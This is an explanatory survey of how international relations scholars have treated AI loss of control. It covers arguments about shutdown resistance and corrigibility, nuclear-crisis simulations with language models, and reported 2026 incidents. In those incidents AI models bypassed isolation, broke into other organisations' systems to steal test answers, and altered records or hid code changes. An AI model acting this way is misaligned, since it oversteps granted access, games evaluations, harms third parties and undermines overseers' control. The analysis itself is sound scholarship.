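# How international relations scholarship has taken up the risk of losing control of AI since 2023

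## What loss of control means, and what international relations studies

International relations is the academic discipline that studies how states deal with one another. In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early decades of computing, and for a long time it remained a concern of computer scientists and a few philosophers. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea reached governments and readers of foreign-policy magazines, and some scholars of international relations began to write about it. They disagree about how seriously to take the risk.

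### The AI terms

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that researchers from many countries wrote for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk more broadly, as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in the wording reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering. A model that its engineers could not stop for an afternoon would meet only the European definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional,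 including one in which a person deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

People can lose control of an AI system through malfunction, speed or careless delegation, even if the system has no goals of its own. They can also lose control because a capable system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and warnings of human extinction mostly concern such systems. Misalignment is the mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Here, a system "pursues" an outcome if it acts so as to bring it about, whether or not the system is conscious.

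A small experiment shows how the mismatch arises. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had always meant getting the coin, so training had rewarded both goals equally, and the agent had learned the wrong one. Mismatches can also come from the instruction itself. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for scoring points, expecting it to win the race, but it went round in circles collecting points.

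Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans on most cognitive tasks, whereas "narrow" AI does only one, such as playing a board game or reading a scan. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. In 1965, Good described how AI could progress from one to the other. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed its designers could design a better machine, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would happen, and how fast, remains in dispute. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), an article by an international relations scholar and two philosophers,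 says that estimates have shortened quickly since then.

### Why a capable system might resist correction

Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would resist attempts to change it or switch it off. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace most of the reasoning behind this view to work that Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did between 2000 and 2014. The reasoning has four steps.

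1. Intelligence does not settle goals. Skill at prediction and planning can serve any end, so a more capable system need not have better aims. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose the goal. Training rewards what a system does and leaves open why it does it, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Shutdown and correction therefore stand in the way of whatever the system pursues. Bostrom's term for this is instrumental convergence.
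4. A capable enough system can act on that incentive. It might hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it on, and its overseers can correct it only while they can still detect and outmatch it.

The obvious remedy, building a system that accepts being switched off, is harder than it sounds. Burden and colleagues explain why, using a result by Nate Soares and co-workers. Suppose a designer sets the numerical value that the system places on having its off switch pressed. If that value is lower than what the system can gain by continuing to run, the system has reason to prevent anyone from pressing the switch. If it is higher, the system has reason to behave badly enough that someone presses the switch. If the two are equal, the system has reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown unless they turn out very well. Researchers call the missing property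 corrigibility, meaning that overseers can easily correct the system.

Each step of the argument has its critics. Some philosophers dispute the claim that intelligence does not determine goals, holding that a sufficiently intelligent being would converge on moral truths. Rendall and colleagues answer that it might recognise those truths and still not act on them. The off-switch result assumes that an AI system maximises a numerical score. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way, so general intelligence does not require it. The Brookings commentary goes further and treats AI models as tools that do only what people tell them, though it grants that a badly specified task could make a very powerful tool dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a severe loss of control depends not only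 on a system being capable and misaligned, but also on people deploying it where it has the access and permissions to do harm.

In February 2026 that report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. It also found that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so its conclusion is already dated. AI agents now play a central part in engineering new AI systems, and the leading models can often detect when researchers are testing them. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, several of its models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into another company's systems.

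### International relations as a discipline

International relations became a university subject after the First World War, when its founders wanted to know why states go to war and what might stop them. Its central question is how states behave when no authority stands above them. Scholars call this condition anarchy, by which they don't mean chaos. States have no equivalent of the police. A state under attack can appeal to the United Nations, but the UN has no army of its own, and any of five governments can veto action by its Security Council. Each state must therefore look after its own safety without being sure what the others intend now or will intend in twenty years.

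The main schools disagree about what follows from this. Realists hold that anarchy pushes states to compete for power or security, whatever their governments say. Liberals think trade, democratic government and international institutions can make cooperation last. Constructivists argue that shared ideas and identities determine what states want and whom they fear, which is why British nuclear weapons alarm the United States far less than North Korean ones. Critical scholars ask whose interests the existing order serves and who decides what counts as a threat.

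The security dilemma is the best-known conclusion drawn from anarchy. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose a government builds a missile defence purely to protect its cities. Its rival can no longer be sure of being able to strike back after an attack, so it builds more missiles, and the first government now faces a larger arsenal even though neither side wanted to attack. Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who gave the idea its standard form in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and that it eases when either condition changes.

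Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. When the threat is punishment, an attacker who expects a gain G, and who thinks the victim will retaliate with probability p and inflict damage D, should hold back if p × D is larger than G. If the damage would be a hundred times the gain, a perceived chance of retaliation just above one in a hundred is enough. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter even when carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and some scholars conclude that secure nuclear arsenals have made it nearly impossible to conquer the states that own them. Threatened punishment deters only if the attacker knows of the threat, believes that holding back will spare it the punishment, and has something it would hate to lose.

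Most of the scholars who write about AI and war work in security studies, the part of international relations concerned with threats and the use of force. During the Cold War that meant mainly armies and nuclear weapons. Many of its scholars have since extended the subject to climate, disease and poverty, and some study how politicians turn an issue into a security threat. Strategic studies is narrower and closer to the military. Its practitioners study how governments use force, or the threat of it, to get what they want. Many have worked in staff colleges, defence ministries and institutes such as RAND, where much of American nuclear strategy took shape in the 1950s. The two fields overlap, but scholars' training affects the questions they ask. Strategists tend to ask what a new technology does for the side that has it, and that question is hard to apply to a machine that serves neither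 side.

### What security scholars wrote about AI before 2023

That habit shaped the early work on AI. Some scholars asked whether autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, would be lawful, whether they would make war easier to start, and who would answer for their mistakes. Others studied the balance of power. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than any particular weapon. Horowitz considered only narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and remarked that there was still little systematic academic work on what AI meant for national security. The next year, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, examined whether applications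 such as drone swarms would favour attackers or defenders, a question drawn from the theory of the security dilemma.

A third subject was nuclear command, where scholars feared that leaders with only minutes to decide would hand part of the decision to machines or trust a machine's warning too readily. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy in London, argued in 2018 that software built on pattern recognition handles context and meaning badly. He thought a program that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In this literature, the danger comes from machines that are too limited or that people trust too much, and the states that deploy them still set the goals.

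There were a few exceptions. In 2016 Kareem Ayoub and Payne published an article on strategy in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that went beyond narrow AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support the idea that humans and an advanced AI might each have reason to strike first, the humans for fear that the machine would gain the upper hand and the machine because it expected them to shut it down. In 2019 Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism, the theory that states seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure they have enough, to the prospect of superintelligence. On this account, a state with a decisive lead might end anarchy by placing itself above all the others. Tinnirello's chapter appeared in a collection on AI safety, not in an international relations journal. Looking back in 2026, Rendall and colleagues say that international relations scholars had written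 overwhelmingly about narrow AI. They have an interest in finding a gap, since their own article fills it, but Horowitz's description of the field in 2018 supports their claim for the earlier years.

### The warnings of 2023

Three events in 2023 put the larger claim before people who work on foreign policy. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. The signatories worried about propaganda and unemployment, but they also raised a larger concern: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Parts of the letter resembled an arms-control proposal. The signatories described the laboratories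 as locked in a race, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The comparison with nuclear war linked AI to one of the oldest subjects in security studies, and a few specialists from that field signed. The first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Angela Kane,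 a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. None of the fifty is listed as a professor of international relations, although the press release mentions political scientists among all the signatories.

The one-sentence statement gave no reasons. Foreign-policy readers could look for them in the works cited in the March letter's footnotes. Those on extreme risk were mainly by AI researchers and philosophers, and included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

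The British government then brought the subject into diplomacy with a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It was attended by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and by the European Union. The government told the UK Parliament that it had also launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models, and that Bengio would lead an international review of the science, which became the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the potential for catastrophic harm, but did not mention extinction. It was unusual for the United States and China both to endorse even this much. By the Paris summit of February 2025, however, policymakers had moved away from existential risk,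 according to the Brookings commentary.

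## Accidents with military AI and AI that pursues its own goals

Writers on security use "loss of control" for two kinds of risk. Operational loss of control refers to accidents with machines that have no goals of their own. Misaligned-AI loss of control refers to a capable system pursuing unintended goals and resisting correction. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) distinguished between the two. They acknowledged that future AGI might pose extreme risks, but set it aside to study present and near-future military systems.

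Some authors are less careful, and "loss of control" had other meanings before AI researchers started using it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, found that in American defence documents the phrase can refer to an enemy gaining control of a nuclear weapon, to stolen information or to a near-miss in air combat.

### How people lose control of a machine with no goals of its own

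The sociologist Charles Perrow published the theory of normal accidents in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that each step sets off the next before anyone can work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators came to believe that the reactor held too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Testing cannot rule out every such interaction, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 4,950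 among a hundred. Adding a safety device also adds possible interactions.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, brought the theory into security studies in 1993 with a history of near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, applied Perrow's reasoning to such weapons in *Army of None* (2018). Software can tighten the coupling between parts, and a program that has learned from data is much harder to inspect than a mechanical part such as a valve.

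Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In Iraq in March 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The decision to fire was the crew's, but they had little time, accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect similar deference from heads of government. Their article introduces 13 studies of how existing AI systems could affect the decision to go to war. They argue that fluent chatbots make the bias worse because users wrongly believe the software has judgement and cares about truth. Leaders who rely on such systems may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. Vold, one of the contributors, is more hopeful and suggests that software could help tired commanders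 by narrowing their options.

Two systems can also go wrong together when neither is faulty. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed a biology textbook above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first, so every round raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Scharre and others fear a "flash war" that works the same way. Suppose two navies' drones each answer a hostile move with a slightly stronger one. Each rule may look sensible to the people who wrote it, but they have not seen the other side's rule, and the exchanges may be over before an officer reads the first report. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles start a war, partly because one cannot interpret a warning shot.

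Nuclear deterrence gives governments a particular reason to delegate launch decisions to machines. An enemy that expects to kill the leadership in its first strike may think retaliation is unlikely, and a machine that would retaliate anyway restores the threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems were more credible because humans had less control over them. But an automated system could also launch in response to a false alarm. If it had a one in a thousand chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance over fifty years would be nearly 5%.

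Leaders can become dependent on machines even if they keep the launch decision for themselves. James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) argued, in Payne's summary, that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. Leaders with less time rely more on software to interpret a warning. Their rival then cannot tell whether a movement of forces reflects the leaders' decision or a program's output, so it cannot read the movement as a signal, and in a crisis each side is likely to assume the worst.

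### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, the King's College London strategist who doubted in 2018 that machines could handle context, has since tested language models as leaders in a crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In each game, two models played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

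In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of other details in those scenarios.

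Newspapers widely reported the 95% figure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, objects that no government would put a language model in that position. Nobody has data from nuclear wars to train one on, and an enemy might deceive it with false inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep the launch decision under human control. Political leaders, democratic or authoritarian, do not willingly give up the most important decision they could face. Armed forces also have little need for AI here, since they choose most nuclear targets in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

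Payne concedes much of this, writing that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions and that the scenarios are "deliberately artificial". The 95% is the share of games in which someone used a tactical weapon at least once, not the probability that a real state would launch. The results are more relevant to the use of AI in advising leaders. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement, but Erskine and Miller worry about how leaders form that judgement. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each use their own AI systems and send the president conflicting assessments. A president who never asks a chatbot whether to launch could still act on an assessment of the enemy produced largely by software. The commentary also warns that manoeuvring missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15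 to 30 minutes to under 10.

The models often deceived their opponents, but this is weak evidence that they had goals of their own, because the prompts cast them as rival leaders and the rules allowed bluffing. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline matters more for misalignment, because it shows that a model can look restrained in one set of tests and behave quite differently in another.

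### What a misaligned system adds

A misaligned AI system's errors follow a different pattern from a faulty radar's because the system has a goal. A radar may miss a real missile or report one that isn't there, but engineers can estimate how often this happens and install a second radar. If two independent checks each miss one fault in a hundred, both will miss about one in ten thousand. This calculation doesn't hold if the system being checked is trying to get past both.

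An AI system that pursues its own goals can plan several steps towards them, including steps that look harmless individually. If it resists correction, it can also plan around its operators' response. Unlike a broken valve, it can conceal that something is wrong. Anthropic describes agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its case studies include agents that altered records and hid changes to code.

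To assess how much harm could result from losing control of AI, Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on axes of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They then divided the range into three grades.

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
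- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are inexact. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both axes, which works poorly for an event that would destroy the whole economy. But the scale is useful because it does not depend on the cause. They expect that either misalignment or what they call "pure malfunctions" could lead to a catastrophe, and that malfunctions would still happen if researchers completely solved alignment. A simple program that launched missiles by mistake would rank far above a misaligned assistant that cheated on a test.

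### Four cases

The Soviet Union built something close to such a program. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Perimeter entered service in 1985. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, it passed authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Perimeter's defenders say it made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm. It was deliberately hard to stop, because it had to survive an attack on the leadership, but it did not plan or have goals. Any disaster it caused would have been operational, and possibly close to the top of Apollo's scale.

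The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was operational too. American regulators reported that a fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within another twenty. The recovery began after the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, but two navies in a crisis have no authority above them that could impose a pause on both.

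The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to classify. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off some safeguards to measure it in full. Two models, one of them unreleased, broke in to steal the answers to the test, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

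This incident partly resembles the accidents Perrow described. The barrier around the test had an undiscovered weakness, and there had been warnings. The AI agents had begun to communicate through an unexpected channel in May and had caused an outage in early July. But unlike the pricing programs of 2011, which followed their rules, these models searched for a way out over many steps. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The developers wanted to measure skill but the models aimed to pass, which is the kind of misalignment seen in the boat-racing game that rewarded points. Still, the models got round a barrier to finish a task, which falls far short of resisting an engineer who tries to stop the task.

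Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) helps to separate the two causes. It covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. That looks like an operational failure, in which the model attacked real systems because people had misinformed it. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

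The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) deliberately left internet access on in later tests, and in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A mistaken connection therefore cannot explain the behaviour by itself, though the decision to allow access made the harm possible.

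A third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerns more ordinary work. Published on 9 October, it lists cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. The news agency IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that in one case a Claude model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic says the practical effects of these actions were minimal. If so, they would count as deviations on Apollo's scale.

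### Did the models go rogue?

Some critics think "rogue" is the wrong word for any of this. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. Such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to overcome humanity in unfamiliar situations, yet so literal-minded that it carried out a harmless request even when the result was disastrous. They hold that general intelligence includes the ability to step back when a plan stops making sense and ask whether to go on, so a generally intelligent system would not behave this way. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun, so a model given a hacking exercise goes on hacking. On their view, the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a will of their own.

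The argument depends on the claim that a general intelligence would question its plans and abandon the ruinous ones. Someone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis will reply that a system can examine its plans thoroughly and still judge them by a standard humans would hate. An AI also does not need general intelligence in this demanding sense to do damage, as Hugging Face found.

The incident reports are also hard to reconcile with the claim that a language model can only continue a story, because Anthropic says its models tried to stop the task in some cases. Archer and Suhendra could reply that stopping was also a continuation of the story, but then almost any behaviour would fit their theory, and the incidents could not be evidence for or against it.

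They are right that nothing here resembles an AI with a lasting plan against its makers. Anthropic calls Claude's actions misaligned but narrow. In the four cases in its September assessment, the models kept to their assigned exercise, did not try to work with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. The incidents do show that capable models sometimes pursue a task by means their developers did not want, even when they have some indication that the harm is real. This supports one premise of the argument that misaligned AI could lead to a loss of control, but leaves open whether later systems would resist correction.

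### Different remedies

Governments have mostly answered the operational danger by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that a person decides on every action. France, Britain and the United States made that pledge for nuclear weapons in 2022, and a 2024 document supported by 61 states calls for human control over all actions critical to nuclear use. Such pledges address outright delegation but do less about automation bias, since a president may approve an output that nobody in the room can check. Human control can prevent a flash war only if commanders accept slower reactions, and each side will hesitate to slow down alone. Other remedies include automatic pauses, fewer links between systems and training people to question AI outputs.

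To guard against misaligned AI, overseers need evidence that a system will do what its makers want when they are not checking or cannot follow what it does. After the July break-in, OpenAI planned changes to training, alignment audits and closer monitoring of the reasoning its models write out as they work. Human approval offers less protection against a misaligned system, because the system may supply the information the person relies on. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate users into granting them more access. Good alignment does not prevent a flash war, because two drone fleets could each be aligned with its own government and still fight a war that neither government wanted.

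Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where people deploy an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because those limits do not require anyone to know in advance why it might fail. Such limits help with both military accidents and AI that pursues its own goals. Tighter limits would have reduced the harm in the incidents of 2026, but they would be less reliable against a system that could find gaps its overseers had missed.

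Confusing the two senses of loss of control leads authors to the wrong evidence or the wrong conclusion. For example, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term broadly enough to cover both a system that exceeds its intended scope and one that subverts its shutdown mechanism. The bill would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such scenarios are. Systems have already exceeded their scope many times, but experts disagree about whether an AI will ever successfully resist shutdown, so a single probability for both would be of little use to Congress.

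The mistake can also make the risk look smaller. AI Frontiers gives good reasons to think that no president will hand the launch decision to a machine, and it presents the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons as part of the wider study of existential risk from AI. But those reasons concern authority that humans grant, and a misaligned system might take access that nobody had granted, as OpenAI's models did on a small scale. Erskine and Miller avoid the confusion by stating at the start which danger they mean. They then say that the danger is leaders ceding responsibility to AI, not AI escaping human control, but they offer little argument for that comparison, since all their evidence is about the leaders. Anyone who counts articles on "loss of control" to measure the discipline's interest in misalignment has to read them first, because many are about failures like the Patriot battery's.

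## How far academic journals and books have taken up misalignment

Uptake is the degree to which a field mentions, assumes, argues about or builds theory on an idea from outside it. Each of these four needs a separate test, because an author can name misalignment once and move on, or can rebuild a theory around it. Counting how often the word appears in journals would be a poor measure of how seriously scholars take the idea.

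### Four degrees of uptake

A *passing mention* is one that an editor could delete without changing the author's argument. Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat with a doctorate in international relations, made one in the conclusion to Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR* (2024), a forum of short essays in *International Studies Review*. He suggested in one sentence that states might someday need to coordinate in case AGI arrived poorly aligned with human preferences, then returned to the difficulty of turning ethical principles into law. In the neighbouring field of international law, Chesterman (2025) also mentioned misaligned objectives and superintelligence as ways AI might turn on humanity.

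A *premise taken from others* is an idea that an author's conclusions depend on but that the author gives no reasons to believe. Weisiger (2025), a scholar of international security, is unusually candid about relying on one. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* claims no expertise on how likely AGI is and asks only what would follow if a country developed it. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it adds no support for the premise. Assuming AGI is also not the same as assuming misalignment. Weisiger expects AGI to bring military advantages to the country that develops it, which is plausible only if the system does what that country wants. A report from CNAS (2026) also assumes AGI, but lists misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways it could affect geopolitics.

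A work counts as an *argument about whether the risk is real* if it gives reasons a critic could dispute for thinking that a capable system would, or would not, pursue unintended goals or resist correction. Rendall and colleagues do this by answering the philosophers who expect a very intelligent being to converge on moral truths. A work arguing that misalignment is a myth would also count, because uptake means engagement with the idea, and a critic can engage with it more closely than a supporter.

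In a *change to theory*, the author alters a concept or adds an actor because of the risk, and would have to undo this if the risk turned out to be imaginary. Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *We’re all going to die?* that the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed "existential security" as a third frame beside national security and human security, arguing that several threats, including AI, made it necessary.

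*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article in a military university journal, proposes a new theory of war for AGI. In one scenario, an American AGI takes over the country's defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours a Chinese AGI judges the American one a near-certain threat, and the two destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology. Neither side is sure who won. Such a war would fit poorly with any theory in which governments fight for political ends, but the scenario doesn't depend on misalignment, because each AGI could be defending its country as instructed.

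### What reviewers found in the journals

The evidence on journals comes from two literature surveys published in 2024, the works they cite, and specialists' judgements published in 2026. It does not include a search of each journal's contents lists, so it can show what specialists noticed but not how many articles exist.

The wider of the two surveys, *AI Technologies and International Relations*, is a *RUSI Journal* article by Bode, the director of the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. It sorts the literature into four established themes and three emerging ones. Work on the balance of power concerns what happens if one country leads in AI, and whether rivalry between the United States and China will become an arms race. Research on governance covers international rules and the obstacles to them. The other established themes are disinformation, including faked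 video and audio, and ethics, especially which military tasks people may hand over to machines.

The emerging themes depart further from the discipline's usual approaches. Some scholars want to rethink technology as a product of society. Others criticise the idea of an AI arms race because it makes competition look inevitable and hides chances to cooperate. A third group looks beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South.

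Misalignment is not among the seven. Bode comes closest to it under governance, when discussing a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should be robust and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Bode asks how anyone would tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. Scholars of ethics also ask how to control AI, but they mostly mean the operational problem of keeping people in charge of decisions that armed forces might delegate to it.

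The omission is some evidence about the field because Bode read widely. The references include articles from *International Security*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *Survival*, the *Texas National Security Review*, the *European Journal of International Relations* and *International Studies Review*. But Bode offers a personal reading of the field and, as a specialist in autonomous weapons, could have missed a few articles on superintelligence or judged them too few to make a theme.

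Bode also found that strategic studies scholars have mostly added AI to their existing concepts and see little need for new ones. In the same issue, Burton's *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* treats realism as a useful starting point and questions whether scholars should discard the security dilemma when they study AI. Johnson's *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, in the *Review of International Studies*, returns to another Cold War idea, that states whose nuclear arsenals rule out all-out war may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The security dilemma and this paradox both concern threats between states.

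The second survey opens the *International Studies Review* forum. Baele and Bukhari begin with a 2022 poll of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. They use the poll to show that the subject is important, but do not discuss the possible catastrophe any further. They divide the literature into work on warfare, on laws and norms, and on strategy, and conclude that AI seems to accentuate existing rivalries and inequalities more than it overturns the international system.

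Neither survey provides much evidence about *International Organization*, *Security Studies* or *International Affairs*, so an article on misalignment in one of those journals would not contradict either survey.

### Two judgements from 2026

Two judgements made since the 2024 surveys agree with them. In one, Rendall and colleagues claim that the discipline has written mostly about narrow AI, and their footnotes support this. Where they introduce loss of control as a danger, they cite an unpublished paper by two of their own group and a magazine essay by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, but no article from an international relations journal. They do cite a 2024 essay on controlling superintelligence by Daniel Deudney, a well-known theorist of international relations, and Devanshu Singh, but it appeared in *Isonomia Quarterly*, outside the discipline's main journals.

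In a September 2026 newsletter, Gunitsky, a political scientist who served on Sears's doctoral committee in Toronto, reported seeing "almost nobody in my field" ask what a threat to the whole species would do to the structure of world politics. Sears was the exception. This is one scholar's impression, and it concerns a narrower question than whether anyone writes about misalignment. Still, Gunitsky knows the field and has less reason than Rendall and colleagues to find a gap.

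### Payne on human and machine minds

Among the essays in the 2024 forum, Payne's *Human versus AIs* comes closest to the subject of misalignment. Payne compares how people and machines make strategic decisions. Natural selection gave people brains suited to living in groups, and so to guessing what allies and enemies intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Engineers train a machine to get the best score on a task, which can be almost anything. Payne sees no way to write human empathy into such a score, because no single value or set of values captures it.

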